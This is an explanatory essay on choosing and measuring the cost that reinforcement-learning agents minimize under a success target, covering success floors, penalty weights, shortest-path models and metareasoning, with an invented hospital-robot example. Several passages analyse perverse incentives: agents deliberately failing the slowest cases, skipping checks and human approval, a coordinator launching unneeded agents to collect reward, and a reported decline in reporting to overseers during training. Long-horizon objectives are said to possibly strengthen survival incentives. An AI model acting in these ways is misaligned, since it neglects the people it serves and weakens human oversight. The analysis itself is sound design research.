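# Choosing and measuring the cost minimized by an agent that must reach a success target

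## What does it mean to reach a goal at the least cost?

Minimum-cost goal-reaching is a problem in reinforcement learning and control theory, the fields that study how machines learn and carry out courses of action. A designer gives a machine a goal, specifies how reliably the machine must reach it, and asks it to do so at the least cost. For example, a warehouse vehicle may have to get to a loading dock without hitting anyone while using as little battery as possible. A program that answers questions by calling paid language models has the same problem if its owner cares about both the error rate and the bill. The designer chooses what counts as cost, which can be time, computation, energy, money, or departure from some customary way of acting, and the choice greatly affects how the machine behaves.

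In this field, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it, such as a robot or a piece of software. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A policy may include chance, as in "at this junction, go left half the time". A trajectory is the record of every situation and action in one attempt. One policy can produce many trajectories because of events such as a lift jamming or a person stepping into a corridor. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward, which is a number for each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. "Expected" reward or cost means the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

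### The constrained problem

Write π for a policy, C for the total cost of a trajectory, and p for the lowest probability of success the designer will accept. The problem is then:

> minimize E[C | π] over all policies π, subject to P(success | π) ≥ p

The number p is the success floor, and 1 − p is the failure allowance. With p = 0.95, five attempts in a hundred may fail. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for simulated robots and defines success as reaching a target without first entering an unsafe region. From some starting points, no policy can achieve a success probability of p. In those cases, the agent ignores cost and maximizes its chance of success.

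How hard it is to meet a floor on the probability of success depends on what counts as success. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of an employee travelling to work. The car has the lowest average time of any option, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train gets the employee there within 40 minutes 99% of the time. The employee should take the car if travel time is the cost to minimize, but the train if the goal is to arrive within 40 minutes with a probability of at least 95%, which makes travel time part of the goal.

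Floors for language models can hide a similar choice. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that directs a cheap model and an expensive one. After each round, the policy accepts the cheap model's answer, accepts the expensive model's correction, or pays for another round, up to four. The method aims to minimize cost at a reliability level the user sets, and it cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-conscious methods. But the agent may return a set of answers, and a question counts as a success if the set contains the right answer or if no sequence of moves would have found it, so a 90% floor is much looser than 90% accuracy.

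The most obvious effect of a floor is to rule out doing nothing. Standing still minimizes almost any cost, so an agent with a cost and no floor will tend to stand still. Pan and colleagues saw this when they varied p for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 10% random noise in its movements. At p = 0, the robot hardly moved, incurred almost no cost and rarely reached the target. With p from 0.1 to 0.7, it reached the target most of the time at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upward, the cost rose steeply with very little additional success. Trained agents can also exceed the floor. In Pan and colleagues' main experiments, p was 0.5, but the hopper succeeded in about 94% of attempts because their training method optimizes success and cost together even after the agent has reached the floor.

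As the problem is written, though, the agent gains nothing from reliability beyond p. The cost then determines nearly everything else about its behavior, including its route, its speed, the tools it uses and whom it involves. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) describes the cost as a way of choosing the most desirable policy among the many that reach the goal. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advises designers to specify in the goal what to achieve but not how, yet in a minimum-cost problem the choice of cost also influences how the agent achieves it.

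### Floors, thresholds and penalty weights

One similar instruction is to maximize success and use cost only to break ties. An agent following it will accept any increase in cost for another hundredth of a percentage point of success. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies this version, looking for the lowest-cost policy among those that reach the target with the highest possible probability. Another option is to cap the cost and maximize success within the cap. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) does this for chains of language-model calls, setting the length of each model's response so that the whole chain is as reliable as possible within a time limit and a budget. Caps are awkward to set because, as So and colleagues point out, no policy can meet a cap that is too low, and a cap that is too high lets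 the agent ignore cost.

A bare threshold is a weaker requirement than any of these, since the agent may adopt any policy that succeeds with probability p or more. The literature calls such an agent a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Defining a limited satisficer*, a 2015 post, that nothing in a threshold implies that the agent will do the minimum and leave the rest of the world alone, although people tend to imagine that it will. A designer who wants minimum effort, he argued, has to define it. A commenter proposed minimizing n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀, where u is how well a solution x does and n counts its effort and its negative externalities, meaning the harm it does to people who had no part in the decision. For an agent that controls the light in a room, adjusting the curtains has a low n and launching a satellite to block the sun has a very high one. This is the constrained problem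 in different notation, with harm to others already included in the cost. Whether minimizing effort alone would make an agent less dangerous is a separate dispute.

The most common method in practice is the penalty weight, a fixed number by which the designer multiplies the cost before subtracting it from the reward. The weight sets how much success is traded for lower cost, and the success rate results from that trade. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for forward speed and penalized it for motor power. At a weight of 0.003 the robot stood still. At 0.001 it ran at about 1.25 meters per second, fast enough to reach the end of the course, and used an average of 775 watts. They could not easily produce a moderate walk with any weight they tried. When they instead required at least 0.5 meters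 per second at the least power, the robot averaged 0.55 meters per second at 143 watts. This requirement is a floor on expected reward, whereas the hospital example below uses a floor on a probability. Their method still uses a weight internally, but adjusts it during training, giving speed more importance while the robot is too slow and less once it exceeds the target.

Other experiments found the same sensitivity to the weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated "ant" to run in a circle. The ant earned reward but incurred very high costs when the weight was 1, and it never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that the same weight led to drastically different behavior in different simulated bodies, so a weight that works for one task is a poor guide to the weight another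 task needs.

For some tasks, there is no right weight for a designer to find by trial and error. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, a base and two regions. From the base the agent must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay put or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves this exactly. If each place instead has a fixed reward, and the first region's is higher than the second's, the highest-scoring agent never visits the second. If the two regions have the same reward, visiting both scores no better than visiting one, so the agent has no reason to divide its time between them.

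Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies the way "meet the floor, then do well on a second objective" ranks them, except in degenerate cases where every policy meets the floor, none exceeds it, or the two objectives agree. They prove similar results for the success-first rule and the bare threshold. Matching the ranking of all policies is a strong requirement. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to rank highest, some reward will do that, but this is little help when the aim is to find the policy. Penalizing only the shortfall below the floor is a closer substitute, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that with smooth penalties an exact match generally requires a weight that grows without limit.

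The difference appears in results as well as in proofs. When So and colleagues solved the constrained problem directly for robots in settings without randomness, their method reached goals about as often as existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost.

### A hospital robot

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a sample to the laboratory, with a success floor of 0.95. The example and its figures are invented. The robot has five plans. It can dash through the ward, take a back route that avoids people, hand the sample to a porter, follow its usual route and try again if it is blocked, or replay a stored script of movements without checking its surroundings.

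| Plan | Success | Minutes | Kilojoules | Compute units | Nats of departure | Staff minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash through the ward | 0.96 | 4 | 30 | 3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Back route | 0.97 | 12 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hand it to a porter | 0.98 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Usual route with a retry | 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Stored script without checks | 0.95 | 7 | 25 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |

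The column of nats shows each plan's KL divergence from the default policy, which is the robot's reference way of acting. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the probabilities of the robot's actions under a plan depart from that default, and it is zero when they are the same.

All five plans meet the success floor, so a threshold alone permits any of them. An agent that maximizes success picks the porter. An agent that minimizes a cost subject to the floor picks a different plan for each of the four costs. Minimizing time selects the dash, at 4 minutes. Minimizing energy selects the porter, at 2 kilojoules, because the robot hardly moves and its meter does not record the porter's effort. Minimizing compute selects the stored script, and minimizing departure selects the usual route with a retry.

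A fifth way to ask the question is to put a penalty weight, w, on minutes. The score is the probability of success minus w times the minutes, and the robot can also stay where it is, which scores zero. If w is below 0.004, the porter scores highest, because its extra two points of reliability are worth the extra five minutes. Between 0.004 and 0.24, the dash scores highest. Above 0.24, every delivery scores less than zero, so the sample stays on the ward. With so few options, a wide range of weights leads to the same choice as the floor. But the designer can't work out that range from "at least 0.95" alone, and its upper limit would change if the corridors got longer.

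A success floor can also make it worthwhile to randomize. The dash succeeds with probability 0.96, slightly more than required. If the robot dashes on 99% of occasions and otherwise stays put, its success rate is 0.95 and its average time falls from 4 minutes to 3.96, provided that an attempt it never starts counts as zero minutes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, explains that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize, and that no fixed weight reliably recovers it. In the hospital example, the weight that corresponds to the mixture is exactly 0.24. At that weight dashing and staying put both score zero, so every mixture of the two is equally good, including never delivering anything. Szepesvári adds that randomizing can be hard to defend in practice, because someone has to justify the random choice.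 A hospital would probably insist that the robot commit to one plan.

The robot does not choose the back route, the only plan that takes no staff time, under any of the four currencies. The measured cost is the quantity that the designer tells the agent to keep low and scores it on. An unmeasured cost is any loss the agent causes that its score leaves out. Staff time is an unmeasured cost under all four currencies, and it ranges from 2 minutes per delivery when the robot minimizes departure to 8 minutes when it minimizes energy. In the energy case, the robot takes those 8 minutes by choosing the porter plan, which saves 13 kilojoules over the back route, roughly what a 10-watt bulb uses in 22 minutes.

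A higher success floor does not reliably protect the staff. At p = 0.97, only the back route and the porter meet it. Minimizing time, energy or compute then selects the porter, the worst of the five plans for the staff. Minimizing departure from the default selects the back route, but only because that route happens to be closer to the default than handing the sample to the porter is.

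## What does an agent do when time is the cost?

When the hospital robot minimized time, it dashed through the ward because no quicker plan met the success target. Planning researchers call the general form of this choice the stochastic shortest path problem. An agent moves among a finite set of states. Each action takes some time and leads to a next state with known probabilities, and the attempt ends when the agent reaches a goal state. The problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected time to the goal.

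Write J(s) for the lowest expected time from state s. It equals the time of the best next action plus the expected time from wherever that action leads, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

> J(s) = minimum over actions a of [ time(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

A computer can solve this by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that the numbers may never settle unless some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state.

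### Attempts that never finish

A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, such as the inside of a permanently jammed lift. If the robot waits there a minute at a time, its expected remaining time J must satisfy J = 1 + J, which no finite number does. Any policy with a chance of getting stuck there therefore has an infinite expected time. If every policy carries this risk, a robot that fails once in a million deliveries has the same infinite expected time as one that always fails.

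A quick fix is to discount, giving each minute slightly less weight than the one before, so that endless waiting has a finite total cost. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, being stuck forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 minutes, so the discount factor sets a penalty for failure that nobody deliberately chose. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, objects that the resulting policy may neither maximize the chance of success nor minimize the cost of the attempts that succeed.

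Kolobov and colleagues propose setting an explicit penalty for failure. In their example, a music fan has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day of the concert. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but might not. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the fan should take the regular flight. In their model, fSSPUDE (a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty), the agent gives up and incurs a penalty D whenever the expected cost of continuing is D or more.

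A penalty for failure does not determine the success rate. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a second costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of D = 4, the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two actions, and its success rate could be 50% or 100%.

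For some tasks no finite penalty seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where climbers risk their lives. In their model for such tasks, called iSSPUDE ("i" for infinite), the agent first solves MAXPROB, the problem of maximizing the probability of reaching the goal while ignoring cost. Among the policies that solve it, the agent then picks the one with the lowest expected cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch's S3P ("stochastic safest and shortest path") has the same two stages and also covers problems with negative costs. The finite-penalty and infinite-penalty models have the same optimal policies if the penalty D is large enough. A penalty of 500 was enough in all the benchmark problems that Kolobov and colleagues tried, though they know of no principled way to choose it.

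iSSPUDE and S3P average the cost over successful attempts only. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, use a different average, "minimum cost given maximum probability", or MCMP. It has the same first stage, but as Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, it also counts the cost of a failed attempt up to the moment when success becomes impossible.

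In Teichteil-Königsbuch's worked example, the best policy succeeds at a cost of 1 with probability 0.90, succeeds at a cost of 2 with probability 0.05, and otherwise reaches a dead end at a cost of 2. The average cost over successes alone is (0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/0.95, or about 1.05. If failed attempts are included up to the dead end, the average is 1.1.

The gap is small there, but it can change which policy is selected. Suppose two policies both succeed 95% of the time, the highest rate possible. The first takes 10 minutes to succeed and 1 minute to fail. The second takes 9 minutes to succeed but wanders for an hour before failing. S3P selects the second because its successful runs average 9 minutes rather than 10. MCMP averages over all runs, so it selects the first, at 9.55 minutes against 11.55. Which policy is better depends on whether anyone needs the robot during that hour.

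*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) keeps both ways of averaging. But it replaces the requirement to maximize the chance of success, which can make an agent overly cautious, with a limit on the probability of failure. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) makes the same change but averages only over successes. Roche et al. argue that if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, its flight time contributes nothing to putting out the fire, so the operator cares only how many drones arrive and how fast.

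| Criterion | Required success | Whose time counts |
|---|---|---|
| fSSPUDE | None; each failure costs D | All attempts, until the agent succeeds or gives up |
| iSSPUDE, S3P | The highest possible | Successful attempts only |
| MCMP | The highest possible | Successful attempts, and failed ones up to the point of no return |
| Otsubo, first version; Roche and colleagues | At least p | Successful attempts only |
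| Otsubo, second version | At least p | Successful attempts, and failed ones up to the point of no return |

### Spending the failure allowance

An agent that minimizes time while meeting a minimum success rate has a reason to fail as often as that minimum permits. Suppose the agent has one attempt, must succeed with probability at least 0.95, and can choose between two routes. The fast route takes 2 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.90, and the slow route takes 10 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.99. Always taking the slow route would exceed the minimum by four percentage points, but the agent gains nothing from the excess. If it takes the fast route a fraction x of the time, its success rate is 0.90x + 0.99(1 − x), which equals 0.95 when x = 4/9. The average time is then (4/9) × 2 + (5/9) × 10, or about 6.4 minutes. Compared with always taking the slow route, this saves about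 3.6 minutes per attempt and raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%.

Roche and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for whole-number costs and a limited total budget. The best policy chooses randomly between at most two deterministic policies, once, before the attempt begins. If neither exactly meets the floor, one lies above it and the other below, and the formula for the mixture gives 4/9 here. Their measure leaves out failed attempts, so the average is 6.6 minutes instead of 6.4, but the mixture is the same.

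A penalty on failure would not produce this behavior. If each failure adds a penalty of D minutes, the expected total is 2 + 0.10D minutes for the fast route and 10 + 0.01D minutes for the slow one. These are equal at D ≈ 89. Below that, the agent always takes the fast route and succeeds 90% of the time. Above it, the agent always takes the slow route and succeeds 99% of the time.

Roche and colleagues found similar jumps in a standard planning problem, in which a vehicle crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tire far from any spare. A planner with a floor and a penalty of 50 for failing reached the goal about 94% of the time even when the floor was 15%. With a penalty of 100, it always reached the goal, whatever the floor. Roche and colleagues' own planner stayed close to the floor at every setting, and when the floor was 2%, it succeeded 2% of the time. Across their nine tire problems,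 the average cost of a successful trip was 10% to 23% lower with their planner than with S3P, averaged over 20 floors.

A planner that solves the stated problem exactly, unlike the hopper of Pan and colleagues, has no incentive to stay above its success floor, so a designer who wants 99% reliability should set the floor at 99% rather than 95%.

### Which attempts fail

The agent can also choose which cases to fail, and it saves the most time by failing the ones that take longest to complete. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cases take 1 minute and the other 5 take 101 minutes, and that the agent can't tell them apart until the first minute is over. Finishing every case takes (95 × 1 + 5 × 101)/100 = 6 minutes on average. If the agent drops every case unfinished after a minute, the average falls to 1 minute and the success rate is 95%. Refusing 5% of cases at random would also meet a 95% success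 target, but the average would only fall to 5.7 minutes.

So the same cases fail every time. If the slow deliveries all come from a distant wing of the hospital, the robot never takes a sample from that wing to the laboratory, yet still meets its success target. The same applies to a clinic with a waiting-time target or a courier with a delivery-time target.

Counting the time of failed attempts makes this worse when failure is quick. Roche and colleagues compare a safe policy that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with a risky one that succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25. The risky policy's failures come early, at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. Its average cost is therefore 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, so the cost minimizer prefers it. They call this a failure-seeking bias. A floor on the success rate limits the bias but doesn't remove it. With a floor of 0.7 and no penalty for failing,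 the agent would choose the risky policy half the time. Its average cost would be 16.5, but its successful attempts would cost 21.4 on average, more than the safe policy's 20.

Leaving failed attempts out of the average removes the reward for failing quickly, but it gives the agent a reason to abandon slow attempts. To solve their version of the problem, Roche and colleagues score each successful attempt as its total cost minus a constant Λ, score each failed attempt as zero, and minimize the expected score. Once an attempt has taken longer than Λ, succeeding gives a positive score, which is worse than the zero for failing. Λ rises with the success floor, so a stricter floor keeps the agent working longer.

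The best action therefore depends on how much time has passed. In one of their examples, a safe action costs 5, works 10% of the time and can be repeated. A risky action costs 1, works 60% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. For some floors, trying the safe action a set number of times and then taking the risky one is better than any policy that ignores elapsed time.

One remedy is to set a minimum success rate for each kind of case. If the slow deliveries must also succeed 95% of the time, the agent can no longer drop them all. The best it can do is refuse one delivery in twenty at random, before it knows which kind it has, for an average of 5.7 minutes per delivery. Protecting the distant wing therefore adds 4.7 minutes to the average. Randour and colleagues study a related problem, in which one policy must perform adequately in each of several possible environments, without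 the agent knowing in advance which one it is in. Both approaches require someone to list the kinds of case beforehand, and an agent can still neglect the hardest cases within any kind.

A floor at every state needs no such list, because it requires the agent's chance of success to be at least 95% from any state it reaches. When the agent discovers after a minute that a case is slow, it may drop that case only 5% of the time. But it can also refuse some cases at the start, so slow cases succeed only about 90% of the time overall, and the average time falls to about 5.5 minutes. From some states, a 95% chance of success will be out of reach. Pan and colleagues' rule for such states is to ignore cost and maximize the chance of success, which could keep a robot working for days on a nearly hopeless delivery. A deadline or a handover to a person would have to end the attempt.

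### Elapsed time and total work

"Time" can mean elapsed time or the total working time of everyone involved, and minimizing one can require the opposite plan from minimizing the other. Suppose an agent must succeed with probability at least 0.95 and can run copies of itself, each with an independent 0.5 chance of solving a problem in 5 minutes. Four copies succeed with probability 0.94, so the agent needs five, which succeed with probability 0.97. Running all five at once takes 5 minutes and uses 25 copy-minutes. Running up to five one after another and stopping at the first success is equally reliable. This takes an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94 attempts, or 9.7 minutes and 9.7 copy-minutes. An agent that minimizes elapsed time therefore runs all five at once, which saves an average of 4.7 minutes but uses 15.3 more copy-minutes.

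An agent that minimizes only elapsed time has no reason to stop at five copies unless adding more slows it down. The gain from each added copy can shrink quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. An agent that minimizes only time would still run the other 80 or so for the remaining gain, however small.

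Recent work on groups of language-model agents measures time and total work separately. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) counts the steps on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and the total steps taken by all agents, which it calls the "sequential-equivalent cost". Adding agents does not shorten the critical path if one of them has a much longer job than the rest. It also warns that redundant agents can inflate the apparent speedup. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of agents, divides the summed running time of all model and tool calls by the time on the clock. For the five copies, that ratio is 25/5 = 5, which overstates the speedup, since they finish only 1.9 times as fast as one copy that stops when it succeeds.

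*Parason* (2026) trains a language model with a reward that penalizes the length of the critical path. It distinguishes splitting a problem into parts, which shortens the path, from running several attempts at the same problem, which uses more total work to improve the chance of a right answer. Rewarding parallelism itself can lead to wasted work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes how the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model rewarded its coordinating agent for real speedup over working in sequence, then reduced that reward to zero during training. According to the survey, this keeps the coordinator from launching unnecessary agents to collect reward.

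### Deadlines and step penalties

Designers who train agents to be quick usually give them a deadline or a penalty for each step, and the two create different incentives. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used a deadline to train a language model to act as a small organization, with a chief executive agent that could hire up to eight specialists. The organization kept the reward it had earned by the deadline. Early in training the deadline was 2 hours, and by the end it was just over 5 hours. Across 12 benchmarks, the trained organizations had the same average score as a single agent with the same number of output tokens, and took about a third of the time.

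Zarov and colleagues also penalized organizations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so the deadline was not the only incentive to work in parallel. Under a deadline, two attempts that earn the same reward before the cutoff score the same even if one ends an hour sooner, whereas an agent minimizing time would always prefer the earlier finish.

They also describe computing a "derived latency" instead of measuring elapsed time, which on a shared computer cluster depends on how busy the machines are, regardless of the agent's choices. The derived latency comes from a fixed model of how long each operation takes and which operations must wait for others, so the same sequence of actions always takes the same time.

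*RetroAgent* (2026) uses a per-step penalty in training a language model to plan chemical syntheses by working backward from a target molecule to available building blocks. The first 20 calls to a chemistry model carry no penalty, and each further call reduces the reward by 0.02, up to a total of 0.3. The agent reaches that cap at call 35. The penalty therefore discourages moderately long searches, but it gives an agent already past 35 calls no reason to hurry or give up.

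Penalizing only unproductive exploration, rather than every step, may save time without reducing success. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent trained with such a penalty to one trained without it. After 100 training steps, the penalized agent averaged 35.2 steps per attempt, compared with 38.5 for the other, and succeeded in 49.3% of attempts, compared with 41.9%. It also revisited fewer places and tried fewer actions whose preconditions were not met. The comparison uses only one training run per setting, but it suggests that a good part of an agent's time can be wasted, and a uniform penalty per step does not separate that waste from useful checking.

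### What haste leaves out

An agent that minimizes time will check something only if the check raises measured success enough to justify the time it takes. In the two-route example, eight extra minutes raise success by nine percentage points, so a one-minute check is worthwhile only if it adds more than about 1.1 points. Asking a nurse whether the corridor is clear, or waiting for someone to approve a plan, may not make the sample more likely to arrive. If so, a robot that counts every minute will skip both, however much the staff value being asked. The designer can make approval part of the definition of success, or stop the clock while the robot waits for a person. If the clock stops, the robot must not be able to continue the job during the pause, since that time would go uncounted.

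Results from the Avalon-M1 organizations fit this reasoning. During training, the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Review takes time, but it can raise the score. Reporting to human overseers earned no reward, and it declined in two of three test scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, it fell and then recovered. The agents still refused harmful actions almost every time. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because it wasn't rewarded, but their experiments don't isolate the cause, so it is unclear whether the deadline contributed.

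### The case for a clock

One advantage of using time as the cost is that it discourages long projects. If some plan meets the floor in 6.4 minutes on average, a time minimizer will not adopt a plan that averages more, so at most one attempt in ten can last longer than 64 minutes. Building a second lift would take more time than it could save on a single delivery. Zarov and colleagues warn that long-horizon objectives may strengthen an agent's incentive to survive and make groups of agents hard to shut down, and minimizing time works against such objectives. However, this argument depends on scoring each task separately. A robot scored on its total time over ten years of deliveries might well build the lift.

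Measuring cost in time also gives the task a clear end. Once the sample is on the laboratory bench, the clock stops and the robot can't improve its score. By contrast, an agent that maximizes its certainty of having succeeded could keep rechecking the sample indefinitely.

But a limit on duration does not limit how many agents can work at once. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Together, that many agents do more than a year of single-agent work every hour.

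## What does an agent do when thinking is the cost?

An agent that minimizes elapsed time can still use a great deal of computation, for instance by running many copies of itself at once. If the designer has it minimize computation instead, the agent must decide how much to think before it acts. More thinking may turn up a better plan, but it also uses more computation. Researchers call this problem metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do.

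### Searching until something is good enough

Economists of the mid-twentieth century usually assumed that a rational person compares all the options and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that nobody had evidence of people doing such calculations in complicated situations. He proposed that people search until they find an option that reaches an "aspiration level", which he later called satisficing. In his example, a homeowner is satisfied with any price of $15,000 or more. Simon defended ignoring the difference between $16,000 and $25,000 by pointing out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

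Simon tried the idea on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal variations over sixteen moves, eight by each player. He looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's possible replies, and tried another move if a reply spoiled the plan. He had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position.

Simon's searcher doesn't need to know the cost of further search. Later theorists assigned a cost to search and derived the aspiration level from it.

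### The value of one more computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the standard theory around 1990. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of computation, or VOC. For a computation k and an agent with beliefs b, it is:

> VOC(k, b) = expected improvement in the decision from doing k and then continuing optimally − expected cost of all that computation

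The agent performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts on what it believes.

A slot machine described by the researcher Megan Kinniment in the post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* makes the rule easy to calculate. Each ticket costs c and carries a random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best one. Suppose the best so far is b. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − b, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − b)/2. Another ticket is therefore worth buying if

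> (1 − b) × (1 − b)/2 > c, which means b < 1 − √(2c)

So the player should stop at the first ticket worth at least 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five reaches it, so the player buys five on average. If c is above 0.5, even the first ticket costs more than it is worth on average.

| Price per ticket | Threshold for stopping | Average number of tickets | Average value of the best ticket | Average spending |
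|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The player maximizes winnings minus spending, yet behaves like Simon's homeowner. Radner writes in *Satisficing* that the same holds for any known distribution of values, provided the draws are independent and each costs the same. He adds that in some fairly simple search problems, no aspiration level is optimal. For example, suppose some machines print only 0.5, while others print 0.6 and 1.0 equally often, and the player doesn't know which kind this one is. At a price of 0.02 per draw, the player should stop after a 0.5 but continue after a 0.6, because the 0.6 shows that a 1.0 is possible.

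The calculation for the slot machine looks only one ticket ahead. That is enough because the best ticket never gets worse, so once another ticket isn't worth its price, it never will be. But *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains that, in general, an agent that looks one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

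Suppose a robot knows that one route works 70% of the time and knows nothing about another. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, the robot's estimate for the unknown route starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one successful simulation and reaches 3/4 after two. One simulation can't change the robot's choice, so a robot that considers only the next simulation never runs any. But two successes in a row would raise its chance of success by 0.05, and they have a probability of 1/3, so the expected gain is about 0.017. The robot needs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so it runs 1.5 on average. Simulating is therefore worthwhile if each simulation costs less than about 0.011.

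Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the slot machine at a price of 0.02, that limit is 50 tickets, ten times the actual average. A single search can still run longer. About once in 70,000 games, the player buys 50 tickets without finding one worth at least 0.8. The player has then spent 1.00, as much as the best possible ticket is worth, and should still buy another, because the money already spent can't be recovered. A designer who needs every search to end by some point has to add a cap.

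### A price and a success floor

The player in these examples trades the quality of the ticket against the price, whereas the agent in the constrained problem must reach a minimum probability of success. Suppose it must obtain a ticket of at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.95, using as few draws as possible. Each draw succeeds with probability 0.1, so the chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.948 for 28 draws and 0.953 for 29. The agent can stop at the first ticket of 0.9 or more and give up after 29 draws, which takes (1 − 0.9²⁹)/0.1, or about 9.5 draws on average.

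Raising the price per draw from 0.02 to 0.08 makes the player without a floor settle for 0.6 instead of 0.8. The agent with a floor pays four times as much but behaves the same, because the policy that needs the fewest draws is the same at every price. A designer who wants that agent to search less has to lower the floor, either by accepting worse tickets or by allowing more failures.

Instead of giving up on the longest searches, the agent could refuse one search in twenty at the start and otherwise draw until it finds a 0.9. This takes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 draws on average across all searches. Giving up on long searches saves no more draws than refusing some at random, because a run of bad tickets, unlike a slow start to a delivery, doesn't help predict how much is left to do. The cap does guarantee that no search exceeds 29 draws.

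Psychologists study both versions of the problem in people. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and judges whether more are going left or right. A common model of this task, the drift-diffusion model, adds up the evidence for each answer and stops when the difference reaches a threshold. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a proof that this procedure maximizes accuracy at a required speed and minimizes decision time at a required accuracy. The designer's choice between these objectives affects only the threshold in the stopping rule.

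### Who works out the stopping rule?

Calculating when to stop thinking also takes thinking. An agent could ask whether that calculation is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. Radner calls this a regression and concludes that at some level it is no longer useful to assume the search is optimal.

One way out is to have the designer do the calculation instead of the agent. A program is "bounded-optimal" for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would perform better. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to the human mind. For a person's method of making a decision, or heuristic, h, they propose:

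> best h = the h that maximizes E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources that h uses]

The cost is an opportunity cost, since effort that a person puts into one decision is unavailable for later ones. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people never have to solve this equation themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it for them and left them with a simple rule that works well enough. Training could do the same for an artificial agent, but the rule it acquired would suit the tasks it trained on. A robot that learned in quiet corridors that checking is rarely worthwhile could keep skipping checks in a crowded ward.

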